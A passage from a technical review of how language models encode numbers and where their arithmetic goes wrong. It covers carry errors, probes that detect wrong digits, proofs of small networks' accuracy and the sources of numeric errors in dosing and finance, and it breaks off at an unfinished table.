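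The fit also doesn't distinguish between a model that stores Φ along a line and one that stores it as an angle. On the 100-circle, each tens digit occupies an arc of 36°, and the units digit determines the position within that arc. The number 69 lies only 3.6° before the tens digit changes to 7. If a model read the tens digit from a slightly inaccurate angle, its errors would therefore also cluster around 9s and 0s, with σ = 0.05 corresponding to 1.8°. Wen and colleagues found that the clusters in the final layer run from 0 to 9 with the two ends far apart, rather than forming a circle. But those clusters mostly reflect the digit the model is about to write, and earlier layers may represent the sum differently.

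### Multiplication doesn't follow the same rule

Long multiplication also ends with adding columns of numbers, so the noise model might work there too. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this in October on five small open models, using 16,991 problems that ranged from multiplying one-digit numbers to multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one.

For Qwen3.5-2B and all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, the formula's best fit had R² = −1.74, which is worse than predicting the average error rate for every product. One likely reason is that carries are much larger and more variable in multiplication than in addition. Φ always stays below 3 with three addends, but it reaches about 17 in 99 × 99. The model also has to compute the digit products before it can add them, and an error there need not involve rounding a carry.

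Carries still make multiplication harder, since accuracy generally fell as the number of columns with carries rose. But most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors had a different pattern. In 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both were even or both were odd). Random wrong digits would match 44.4% of the time, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits share the right one's parity.

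| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Separate number circles would explain this well. If a model gets a digit wrong on the 5-circle but right on the 2-circle, the answer must be off by an even amount. However, Bolton and colleagues looked only at the answers. As the next step, they propose using probes and patching to check whether parity remains readable in the activations when the digit is wrong.

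The units digit provides weaker evidence. Qwen3.5-2B's errors there had the right parity 89.8% of the time, but three quarters of all products are even and the model tends to write even digits. Guessing with the same tendency would get the parity right 79.1% of the time. The pattern disappears in the two highest columns, which only the largest products reach. In those columns, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one, which looks more like a carry problem.

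Llama and Gemma match parity no better than chance. They also get most products wrong, and answers that are close to guesses might obscure any structure. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-0.8B is more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B yet has a much weaker parity pattern. An auditor therefore can't assume that an error pattern found in one model will appear in another, even within the same family.

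### Why GPT-J misses by ten

The clearest link between circles and errors comes from a much older model, GPT-J. In an appendix, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined its wrong numerical answers to sums of two numbers below 100. Of these, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J doesn't fail at carrying, because sums with a carry were not significantly more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors. A forgotten carry makes an answer 10 too low, but only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. It could explain the wrong answer 37 + 45 = 72, but not 31 + 45 = 66, where there is nothing to carry.

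They trace the errors to the step that turns the helix for the sum into scores for the possible answers. Across all sums, these scores most often rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly, as 72 and 92 did in the example of 37 + 45. The scores also tend to decline as the candidate answers get larger, which would explain why GPT-J answers 10 too low more often than 10 too high.

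This explains why GPT-J is more likely to answer 72 than 81 when the right answer is 82. It doesn't explain why the model might get 37 + 45 right but another sum with the same answer wrong. The preference for smaller numbers suggests that GPT-J will make more errors on larger sums, which it does, but testing the model would reveal that anyway.

GPT-J and Qwen3-4B can thus both write a tens digit that is off by one, but for different reasons. Qwen3-4B writes one digit at a time and makes this error mostly near a carry threshold. GPT-J chooses the whole answer as a single token, and its errors don't depend on carries in this way. Someone who saw only one wrong answer couldn't tell which cause produced it.

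### Which predictions need the activations?

An auditor can identify the columns most likely to go wrong in a long sum from the digits alone. With σ = 0.05, the noise formula predicts that 98% of carry errors occur in columns next to a correct digit of 9 or 0, though only a fifth of columns are in that position. The auditor can check how strongly a particular model follows this pattern from a batch of its answers, without seeing its activations. Locating token boundaries also takes only the length of the numbers and the model's tokenizer.

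Such a prediction is of little use for checking a finished figure, because calculating the risk requires the correct digits, and an auditor who has those can compare them with the model's answer. It also rules out few sums, since about nine in ten sums of ten-digit numbers contain at least one risky column. The prediction is more useful for designing tests, because a few hundred sums with 9s and 0s in their answers should reveal more carry errors than the same number of random sums.

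Researchers need activations to explain why a model gets one problem right and another wrong when the digits give both the same risk. For example, 142 + 231 + 324 and 251 + 123 + 223 both have a carry potential of 0.97 in the hundreds column, so the formula assigns each a 27% chance of a false carry. They also need activations to find the cause of an error. Kantamneni and Tegmark could reject a forgotten carry as the cause in GPT-J by sorting its answers, but they had to examine the model's scores and neurons to find a better explanation. Researchers will likewise have to examine Qwen3.5-2B's internal state to establish whether it keeps parity separate from the rest of a digit.

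## Can a model's activations reveal that a number is wrong?

When a language model writes a wrong number, its activations may still carry information about the right one. A probe that reads this information could warn an auditor about a specific figure without anyone working out the answer. Researchers have built several such detectors since 2025. They work well on the kind of sums used to train them but less well in ordinary text. Many published scores come from tests in which half the answers were wrong.

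### Two probes that disagree

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* tests detectors that compare a probe for the model's own answer with a probe for the correct one. The tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024 that writes one digit at a time. The researchers gave it sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327+471=, and recorded the activation at the equals sign. Their probes predicted only the first digit of the result, the hundreds digit. The model got that digit wrong in all but one of its 3,329 wrong answers to 319,972 sums.

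The circular probe looks for the digit on a circle. Two lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, turn the activation x into two coordinates, and the angle of that point gives the digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)

ŷ = 10θ/2π

The function atan2 returns the angle that belongs to a pair of coordinates. An angle of 252°, for example, gives the digit 7.

The researchers picked 800 sums, half of which the model had got wrong, and tested the probes on the 30% they hadn't used for training. In the last few layers, the circular probe read the model's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit over 90% of the time. A probe that copied the model's answer would find the correct digit in half of these cases. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as well as the circular probe. A probe that read the digit along a straight line did poorly.

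They then compared five detectors. Three check whether two separately trained probes agree, and a fourth trains two circular probes together and uses the difference between their angles. The fifth is a small network trained directly on examples of right and wrong answers. Most were over 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. The researchers used the small network in their later experiments because it performed best. Its design doesn't rely on a circular encoding, so people can build a detector without knowing how the model encodes numbers.

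### Does the probe find the answer or compute it?

The probe for the correct digit might be adding the two input numbers itself. To test this, the researchers trained probes on layer 5 to recover the digits of both inputs, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. If the probes could add, they should also have recovered the first digit of the sum at that layer, but they did so reliably only much later in the network.

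This rules out the simplest form of the worry. But the later layers may contain a nearly finished sum, such as a column total and a separate estimate of the carry, which the probe may learn to complete. The researchers conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information rather than read a clean copy of the answer. An alarm therefore doesn't show that the model had computed the right number.

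The detectors could also be picking out error-prone sums instead of wrong answers. In several other models, errors cluster where the carry potential is close to a whole number. If this is also true of Gemma 2 2B, most of the wrong answers in the test came from such sums and most of the right ones came from other sums, so a detector could score well by telling the two kinds of sum apart. Such a detector would also flag right answers to error-prone sums. Comparing wrong answers with right answers to equally error-prone sums would show whether the detectors do this.

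### From bare sums to ordinary text

The researchers next had Gemma 2 2B solve word problems that need only addition and write each step as an equation. Detectors trained on bare sums recognized wrong steps with about 85% accuracy, without further training. When the model could phrase its steps freely, the best detector's accuracy dropped to 72%, and a pair of separate circular probes reached 61%. Guessing would score 50%.

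They also tried to use the detector to correct errors. After a flagged step, they added a sentence such as "That step looks suspicious" and let the model redo the calculation. Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 right ones. The best wordings corrected 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 right steps unchanged. Roughly half of the 685 steps were wrong, so the detector must have missed almost half of the errors, and the retries fixed only about 6% of all errors.

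The text used for training can matter more than the design of the probe. Štefánik and colleagues built a probe from sine waves. For each number n from 0 to 999, it computes values of the form

a·sin(fn + φ)

and it learns the strength a, frequency f and shift φ of each wave. It then picks the number whose values best match the activation. In recipes, legal dates, medical codes and mathematical text, it identified numbers that it hadn't seen in training with over 90% accuracy in most of the layers and models tested. The eight models whose embeddings they compared came from three families, and all had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The same design can therefore work on different models, although the researchers fitted a new probe to each.

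In Llama 3.2 1B, however, probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts didn't transfer to natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. A probe trained only on bare sums may therefore be unreliable for checking invoices.

### Do badly encoded numbers cause errors?

Before a model does any arithmetic, auditors can also use a probe to look for numbers it encodes poorly. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, researchers trained an earlier sine-wave probe on input embeddings. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition test used only one of these as an input, the number 4, which appeared in about 0.4% of the sums but 4.6% of the wrong ones.

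Misread numbers are thus a warning sign, but most errors involve numbers that the probe reads correctly. Across six models, the probe misread a number in between 1% and 41% of the addition errors, and it misread none in Llama 3 8B's subtraction errors. A failed probe also doesn't mean that a model calculates badly. The probe largely failed on OLMo 2 32B, whose number embeddings don't follow the usual wave pattern, yet this model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong.

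The researchers then adjusted the four misread embeddings in Llama 3 1B until the probe could read them. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This repair requires only the value of each number, so it can improve answers that nobody has checked.

The larger improvements that Štefánik and colleagues report don't have this advantage. They took wrong answers to multiplications and divisions and steered the activation h towards a vector e_y that their probe reads as the correct result y:

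h̃ = αh + (1 − α)e_y

With the best α for each case, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and up to 42% of the division errors, which is evidence that the wave pattern influences the output. But the researchers had to know y to choose the vector, so the experiment doesn't give auditors a way to correct errors when they don't know y.

They also looked for correct results that the model had computed but not written. In Llama 3.2 3B, their probes found the right result in some layer for 26% of the wrong multiplications and 94% of the wrong divisions. These rates count a match in any layer, which gives the probes many chances to match the right result, and an auditor wouldn't know which layer to believe. The probes also failed to find the result for 26% of the multiplications that the model got right.

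### Checking a digit against its column and carry

Wen and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3-4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers. At the fifth digit of the answer, probes on the final layer read the last digit of the column total with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. A probe for whether the model's digit was correct reached only 82.4%. They attribute this to activations for right and wrong digits merging gradually near a carry threshold, without a sharp boundary.

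They therefore tried an indirect check, using one probe to estimate the column total and another to estimate the carry potential. The model's digit passes if it equals the estimated column total plus a plausible carry, ignoring tens. A carry is plausible if it can be obtained by rounding down a value within a tolerance δ of the estimated potential. If the digit fails, the method replaces it with the digit the two probes imply.

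In the earlier example, 142 + 231 + 324 = 697, the hundreds digits add up to 6 and the carry potential is 0.97. If the model writes 7 in the hundreds place and the probe estimates the potential at 0.95, then with no tolerance the carry must be 0, and the method corrects the 7 to a 6. With a tolerance of 0.1, a carry of 1 is also plausible, so the method accepts the wrong digit. The tolerance keeps the method from changing correct digits when the potential is near a threshold, but it also makes the method miss some of the most common errors.

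The table compares this check with three other methods on Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 86.3% |
| Consistency check, δ = 0 | 44.4% | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| Consistency check, δ = 0.1 | 30.5% | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| Replacing the digit with a probe's reading of the correct one | 31.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% |
| Steering towards a probe's prediction | 30.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% |
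| Re-prompting | 0.08% | 99.98% | 79.9% |

None of these methods needs the right answer once its probes are trained, but the best one raised the share of entirely correct sums only from 28.1% to 32.4%. The carry estimates are weaker than the column total estimates. In a separate test with no tolerance, replacing the probe's estimate of the carry with the true value raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while doing the same for the column total raised it only to 90.5%. On Qwen3-8B, replacing the digit with a probe's reading worked better than the consistency check.

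The re-prompting row can't be right if all its figures cover the same digits. Keeping 99.98% of the correct digits would leave at least 86.2% of all digits correct, but the table reports 79.9%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the wrong digit remains in the model's working memory and that regenerating it adds noise. That could explain why re-prompting corrected so few errors, but not how accuracy fell by six points when almost every correct digit stayed correct.

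The same calculation gives exactly the reported accuracy for re-prompting on Qwen3-8B. For the consistency check with δ = 0.1, it gives 88.8% on Qwen3-4B, compared with the reported 89.6%, and 79.5% on Gemma 3 4B, compared with the reported 84.9%. The columns may therefore count different digits, perhaps because changing one digit affects the ones after it. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the row is poor evidence that re-prompting makes answers worse.

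### Nine errors and 99 false alarms

In ordinary use, Gemma 2 2B got only about 1% of its three-digit sums wrong, compared with half of those in the detector test. This difference matters a great deal for an auditor. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of wrong numbers (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of right ones (its specificity). An auditor runs it on 1,000 numbers, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
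|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Right numbers | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detector finds nine of the ten errors, but only about 8% of its alarms are real. If p is the share of numbers that are wrong, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, the share of real alarms is

s·p / (s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p))

With s and t both at 90%, it depends heavily on p:

| Numbers that are wrong | Alarms that are real |
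|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 5.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

For half of the alarms to be real when 1% of the numbers are wrong, the specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

Such a detector can still save work. The auditor could check 108 numbers instead of 1,000, and the error rate among the rest would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. The benefit depends on how much work each check takes, which is very little if a calculator can recompute the number. But the detector's result alone isn't enough to reject a figure or prove it right.

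The second row of the table corresponds to Gemma's word problems, where 5.9% of the properly formatted steps were wrong. The real detector was less sensitive there than the one in the example. Assuming half of the 685 test steps were wrong, it caught 52% of the errors and flagged 6% of the correct steps. At those rates, 1,000 ordinary steps would produce about 31 true alarms and 60 false ones.

### Output probabilities and repeated sampling

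Auditors can find some warning signs without looking at activations. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that the two smallest models tended to give their answer a lower probability when it was wrong. Auditors can also ask a model the same question several times and distrust answers that vary.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods with a linear probe on 200 mathematics problems, which Qwen2.5-3B solved in written steps. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare errors are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

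| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activation at the last token | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.823 |
| Probability of the generated text | 0.676 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.674 |

The probe also needs much less compute than sampling five answers. But 0.953 is at the high end of the results. The same kind of probe scored 0.737 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.724 on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored 0.80 on the 3B model in another test on 89 problems.

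Knowing that an answer was probably wrong didn't help the researchers correct it. When they generated twelve solutions per problem with the 3B model, letting the probe choose gave 62% accuracy, while taking the most common answer gave 75%. Asking the model to revise its work lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. Even when the researchers asked it to revise only the answers they knew were wrong, accuracy rose by one point.

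*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 4B and 8B Qwen3 models that write long solutions to hard mathematics problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, so most of what the probe detected could be detected from the text alone. This casts doubt on Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the text hides the error signal. The text classifier in their comparison scored 0.59, but it saw only the first step of each solution.

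Subhnil and colleagues also asked whether a probe could locate the mistake. They restarted wrong solutions from many intermediate points to find the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. The probe missed 81% of the 8B model's failures of this kind when they flagged only solutions it gave less than a 50% chance of being correct. These are general reasoning failures, and few may be arithmetic errors, but an auditor checking a long calculation also has to find the line where it went wrong.

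### Checking the graph of a computation

The most detailed method traces how the model produced each step. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues replaced the multilayer perceptrons of Llama 3.1 8B with networks of interpretable features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For every step the model wrote, they built a graph showing which tokens and features influenced the next output. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the step was correct from general properties of the graph, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected.

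They tested it on expressions with single-digit numbers and up to ten operations, and on word problems:

| | Arithmetic expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that were wrong | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC of the graph method | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUROC of the best score based on outputs | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Right steps flagged when the graph method catches 95% of errors | 37% | 80% |

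The linear probe did barely better than guessing, unlike the probes on Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason is that it used the average activation over a whole step, while the Gemma probes read only the token just before the result.

The graph method was clearly the best of those tested, but most of its alarms would still be false because errors are rare. Among 1,000 arithmetic steps, 12 would be wrong. The method would catch about 11 of them and raise around 366 false alarms. It also transferred poorly to other tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic expressions scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best output-based score, although one trained on all the tasks together did about as well as the specialized ones.

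The graph can also suggest the cause of an error. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and Zhao and colleagues traced it to an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model continued with 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept and think the method takes too much computation for routine checking.

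## Can a known mechanism prove that a network's arithmetic is correct?

A detector can only flag a particular figure as probably wrong, whereas a proof would guarantee in advance how often a network is right across a stated set of inputs. Researchers have proved such guarantees for a few small networks using what they knew about each network's mechanism, but none of these proofs covers a language model's arithmetic.

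### What such a proof looks like

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a program C computes a lower bound on accuracy from a network's weights. A mathematical argument shows that this bound can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy over all inputs in the set

A program that always returns 0 also meets this condition, but its guarantee is worthless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

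The simplest useful program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, which gives its exact accuracy. This is easy for addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 input pairs. But there are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and testing them all at a million sums per second would take over three million years. A proof for such inputs needs a shortcut, and knowing the mechanism may provide one.

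### How understanding shortens a proof

The networks in *Compact Proofs* pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 instead of adding them. Each has one attention head and no MLP, and the 151 trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

Knowing the mechanism removes most of the checking. Instead of checking the input 9, 5, 2, 7, the researchers can check simpler inputs such as 9, 5, 5, 7 and 9, 2, 2, 7. Attention averages over the numbers it reads, so a mixture of 5 and 2 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The researchers therefore need to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. Other shortcuts avoid checking even these, for instance by assuming the worst case for all numbers well below the largest.

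| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking all triples | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 31.6% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they replace more of the network with worst-case assumptions. The last simplification saves no computation at this size, though it would for larger networks. The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. A better way of bounding sums raised the guarantee in the third row from 34.9% to 70.2% with the same amount of computation.

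### Small errors that add up

The attention scores depend mainly on one pattern, the size of the number. It is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so keeping only this pattern causes little error. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices together, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

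The same thing happens with ordinary sums. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their total is typically about 10, but it could be as large as 100. The proven bound has to be 100 unless the errors can be shown to cancel. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel. In a network that adds on circles, everything outside the main frequencies would be a source of such errors.

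### Modular addition as the area under a curve

Proofs are easier for idealized networks. Wang and colleagues and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) both prove that a network whose weights are exact waves with random starting angles adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the hidden layer gets wider. A trained network has a fixed number of neurons and slightly irregular waves, so a proof about it also has to bound these deviations.

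In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for the MLP in networks that use the Pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers had only tested that this MLP doubles the angle of the midpoint. Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so in a network with modulus 59 and 512 neurons.

Each neuron responds to a wave in a + b that is shifted by an angle φ, and its output weight for the candidate answer c is a wave shifted by 2φ. The angles φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like adding thin rectangles to estimate the area under a curve. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ from −π to π:

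∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos w(a+b−c)

As before, w is 2πk/p, and the right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer.

To bound the error of a finite sum, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits how far it can stray from the top of each rectangle. The resulting bound holds for all a, b and c, and the time needed to compute it grows with the number of neurons plus p rather than with the number of pairs. The table gives the errors relative to the average size of the integral:

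| Frequency | Measured error | Proved maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The proved error bounds are 10 to 16 times as large as the measured errors, mainly because the proof can't take into account how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. Results were similar in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151, of which 100 fully matched the expected pairing of input and output frequencies. In those 100, the measured error was below 10% for most frequencies, and the median proved bound was 40%.

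These bounds apply to the MLP's output and don't guarantee that any sum is correct. Suppose the four frequencies count equally and a equals b, the easiest case for the Pizza algorithm. The right answer then scores 4 and the best wrong answer about 1.9. The proved maximum errors allow each score to be off by about 1.4, enough to put the wrong answer first. The measured errors amount to only about 0.1.

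Most neurons in these networks also carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which the main explanation leaves out. This wave contributes most to the right answer when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. The second wave explains why the logits fit the Clock formula better (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula (R² = 0.86).

### Guarantees for networks that combine permutations

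Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proved bounds on the accuracy of whole networks. The networks' main task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. In modular addition, a simpler task of the same kind, adding a number rotates points around a circle. Rearranging five objects instead rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and the trained networks use such sets of points.

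The proof starts with an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of this network's symmetry, the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair, so one calculation gives the margin for all 14,400. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is smaller than the margin for some pair, the real network must get that pair right.

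Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half, and the average guarantee was 50.4%. Testing every pair of inputs showed that all the networks were essentially perfect. The proofs failed mostly where a network didn't fit the explanation, and the average guarantee was 91.7% among the 55 networks with no known deviations from it. A failed proof therefore suggests that the researchers don't fully understand the network, rather than that it makes mistakes.

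The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. The saving is trivial here but would increase with the size of the group.

An older explanation of the same networks gave a guarantee of 0% in every case. Its proponents had supported it by intervening on the activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the explanation couldn't fit, the results still favored it. An explanation can therefore pass such tests and still be too incomplete to prove anything.

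### Small transformers that add and subtract

Addition of long numbers has far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyzed a one-layer transformer that handled each digit in a separate stream, and explained a rare kind of failure. The network was about 99% accurate but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For example, it answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1,001.

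Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers on numbers with 5 to 15 digits, and made long carries more common in the training data. They derived an exact left-to-right algorithm from the trained networks. It marks each column as producing a carry, not producing one or, if its digits add up to 9, undecided until the columns to the right determine whether there is a carry.

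In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the column to their right. The units add up to 13, so both columns carry and the answer starts with 1. Models that look only one column ahead fail in this case.

Quirke and colleagues tested each network on a million questions. In 29 networks, fewer than ten answers were wrong for each operation the network had learned. The table leaves out the one-layer network and those that started from a trained addition network:

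| Networks | Wrong additions per million | Wrong subtractions per million |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only, 5–13 digits | 0–3 | – |
| Addition only, 14 digits | 199 | – |
| Addition only, 15 digits | 10 | – |
| Subtraction only, 5–12 digits | – | 1–6,672 |
| Both, 5–8 digits | 0–2 | 0–7 |
| Both, 9–13 digits | 0–399 | 10–4,164 |

Even a perfect score on this test isn't a proof. With no errors in a million random questions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.7 per million (at 95% confidence). Five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, so about 37,000 of them could have wrong answers. Testing every sum could settle the matter for five-digit numbers, in less than three hours at a million sums per second, but not for 13-digit numbers, which have far too many possible sums.

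The algorithm is exact, but the evidence that the networks follow it comes from experiments. In a five-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 components on their map and replaced the other 104 with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. This is strong evidence for the map, but a proof would have to explain the missing 6%. In the networks that both add and subtract, the map missed several attention heads that could stand in for each other, so removing any one of them had almost no effect.

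### Building the circles in

Designers can specify circular encodings in advance instead of looking for them in a trained network. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, a Fourier number embedding from 2025 that represents a whole number as one token. FoNE encodes the value in fixed sines and cosines with periods based on powers of 10, and the model's output can be decoded in the same form. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a similar encoder with periods from 0.001 to a trillion, plus separate signals for the number's rough size and its sign.

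For whole numbers below 10,000, periods 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are enough:

| Period | 4,725 | 1,300 | Sum of the angles | 6,025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 90° | 0° | 90° | 90° |
| 1,000 | 261° | 108° | 369°, the same as 9° | 9° |
| 10,000 | 170.1° | 46.8° | 216.9° | 216.9° |

This design gives every number in the range a fixed, unique input code, which an auditor can read with a formula instead of a trained probe. It rules out badly encoded numbers like the few that researchers found in Llama 3 1B. Adding the angles also gives the right code for the sum, including any carries.

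But the design doesn't make the later layers add the angles. They still have to learn when to add, which numbers to use and how to rotate by the right amount, and they can get any of this wrong. On the 10-circle, an output angle that is off by more than 18° gives the wrong last digit, even if the input was exact.

The layers also have to be wide enough. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer can add m numbers modulo p without error only if its width grows at least in proportion to m/p. The correct answer repeats every p steps as the total rises, so the network's score for each answer has to rise and fall many times, and each ReLU neuron can add only one bend.

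Designers could also set the weights of the calculation by hand. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a list of the smallest transformers that can add ten-digit numbers, with separate categories for trained and hand-coded weights. He describes the hand-coded ones as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition. They don't show that training would find the same solution. Models also need only 99% accuracy to qualify for the list.

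### Why these proofs don't reach language models

Proofs like these have to be written by hand for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate them with a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. If ε is the largest possible gap between the description and the real activations, then

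ε_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ · ε_(ℓ−1) + e_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the most that layer ℓ can magnify an error and e_ℓ is the new error it adds. If every layer could at worst double an error, 32 layers could magnify it about four billion times. The method gave useful bounds within single MLP layers of a small language model, but none for the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the gap between GPT-2's layers and the interpretable networks that researchers substitute for them. The gap was substantial in every layer and larger in later ones. Training a substitute with verification in mind reduced the proved gap by about 90%, but Ladner and Althoff still couldn't combine the results for individual layers into a guarantee for the whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved statements about attention that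 hold for all small changes around a single input. An auditor would need a proof that covers all the sums in some range.

Even tiny networks are difficult to understand fully. *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of small networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). One has ten parameters and picks the smaller of two numbers. From its weights, the researchers calculated that it would fail on about one in 13,000 inputs, when the two numbers are nearly equal, and this matched the measured rate. The largest network they believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters, and they did not manage to understand one with 432. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random testing does.

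It is also hard to define which inputs a proof about a language model should cover. A computer can test every prompt of the form "a+b=" with numbers up to 999, but nobody can list every invoice or report in which the model might have to add, or define them precisely enough for a theorem. A guarantee for the bare sums wouldn't carry over to these documents, because the surrounding text also changes the activations that the proof has to bound.

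## Where do numeric errors arise in finance, drug dosing and code?

When a language model works on an invoice, a prescription or a program, most numeric errors have one of five causes: a wrong value from the source, a wrong formula, a wrong unit or scale, wrong arithmetic, or wrong copying or rounding of the result. Studies from 2025 and 2026 group these errors in different ways, but they suggest that most wrong figures come from steps other than arithmetic, especially from using the wrong value.

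### One dose, five errors

Suppose a doctor prescribes 0.1 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight for a patient who weighs 68 kg. The drug comes as a solution with 2 mg in each millilitre. The correct calculation is

0.1 mg/kg × 68 kg = 6.8 mg

6.8 mg ÷ 2 mg/mL = 3.4 mL

This calculation involves no carrying, so for the arithmetic error, suppose the patient gets two doses a day and the model adds them. The correct total is 6.8 + 6.8 = 13.6 mg, or 6.8 mL. If the model doesn't carry the 1 from 8 + 8, it gets 12.6 mg, or 6.3 mL.

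| Cause | What the model does | Result | Compared with the right amount |
|---|---|---|---|
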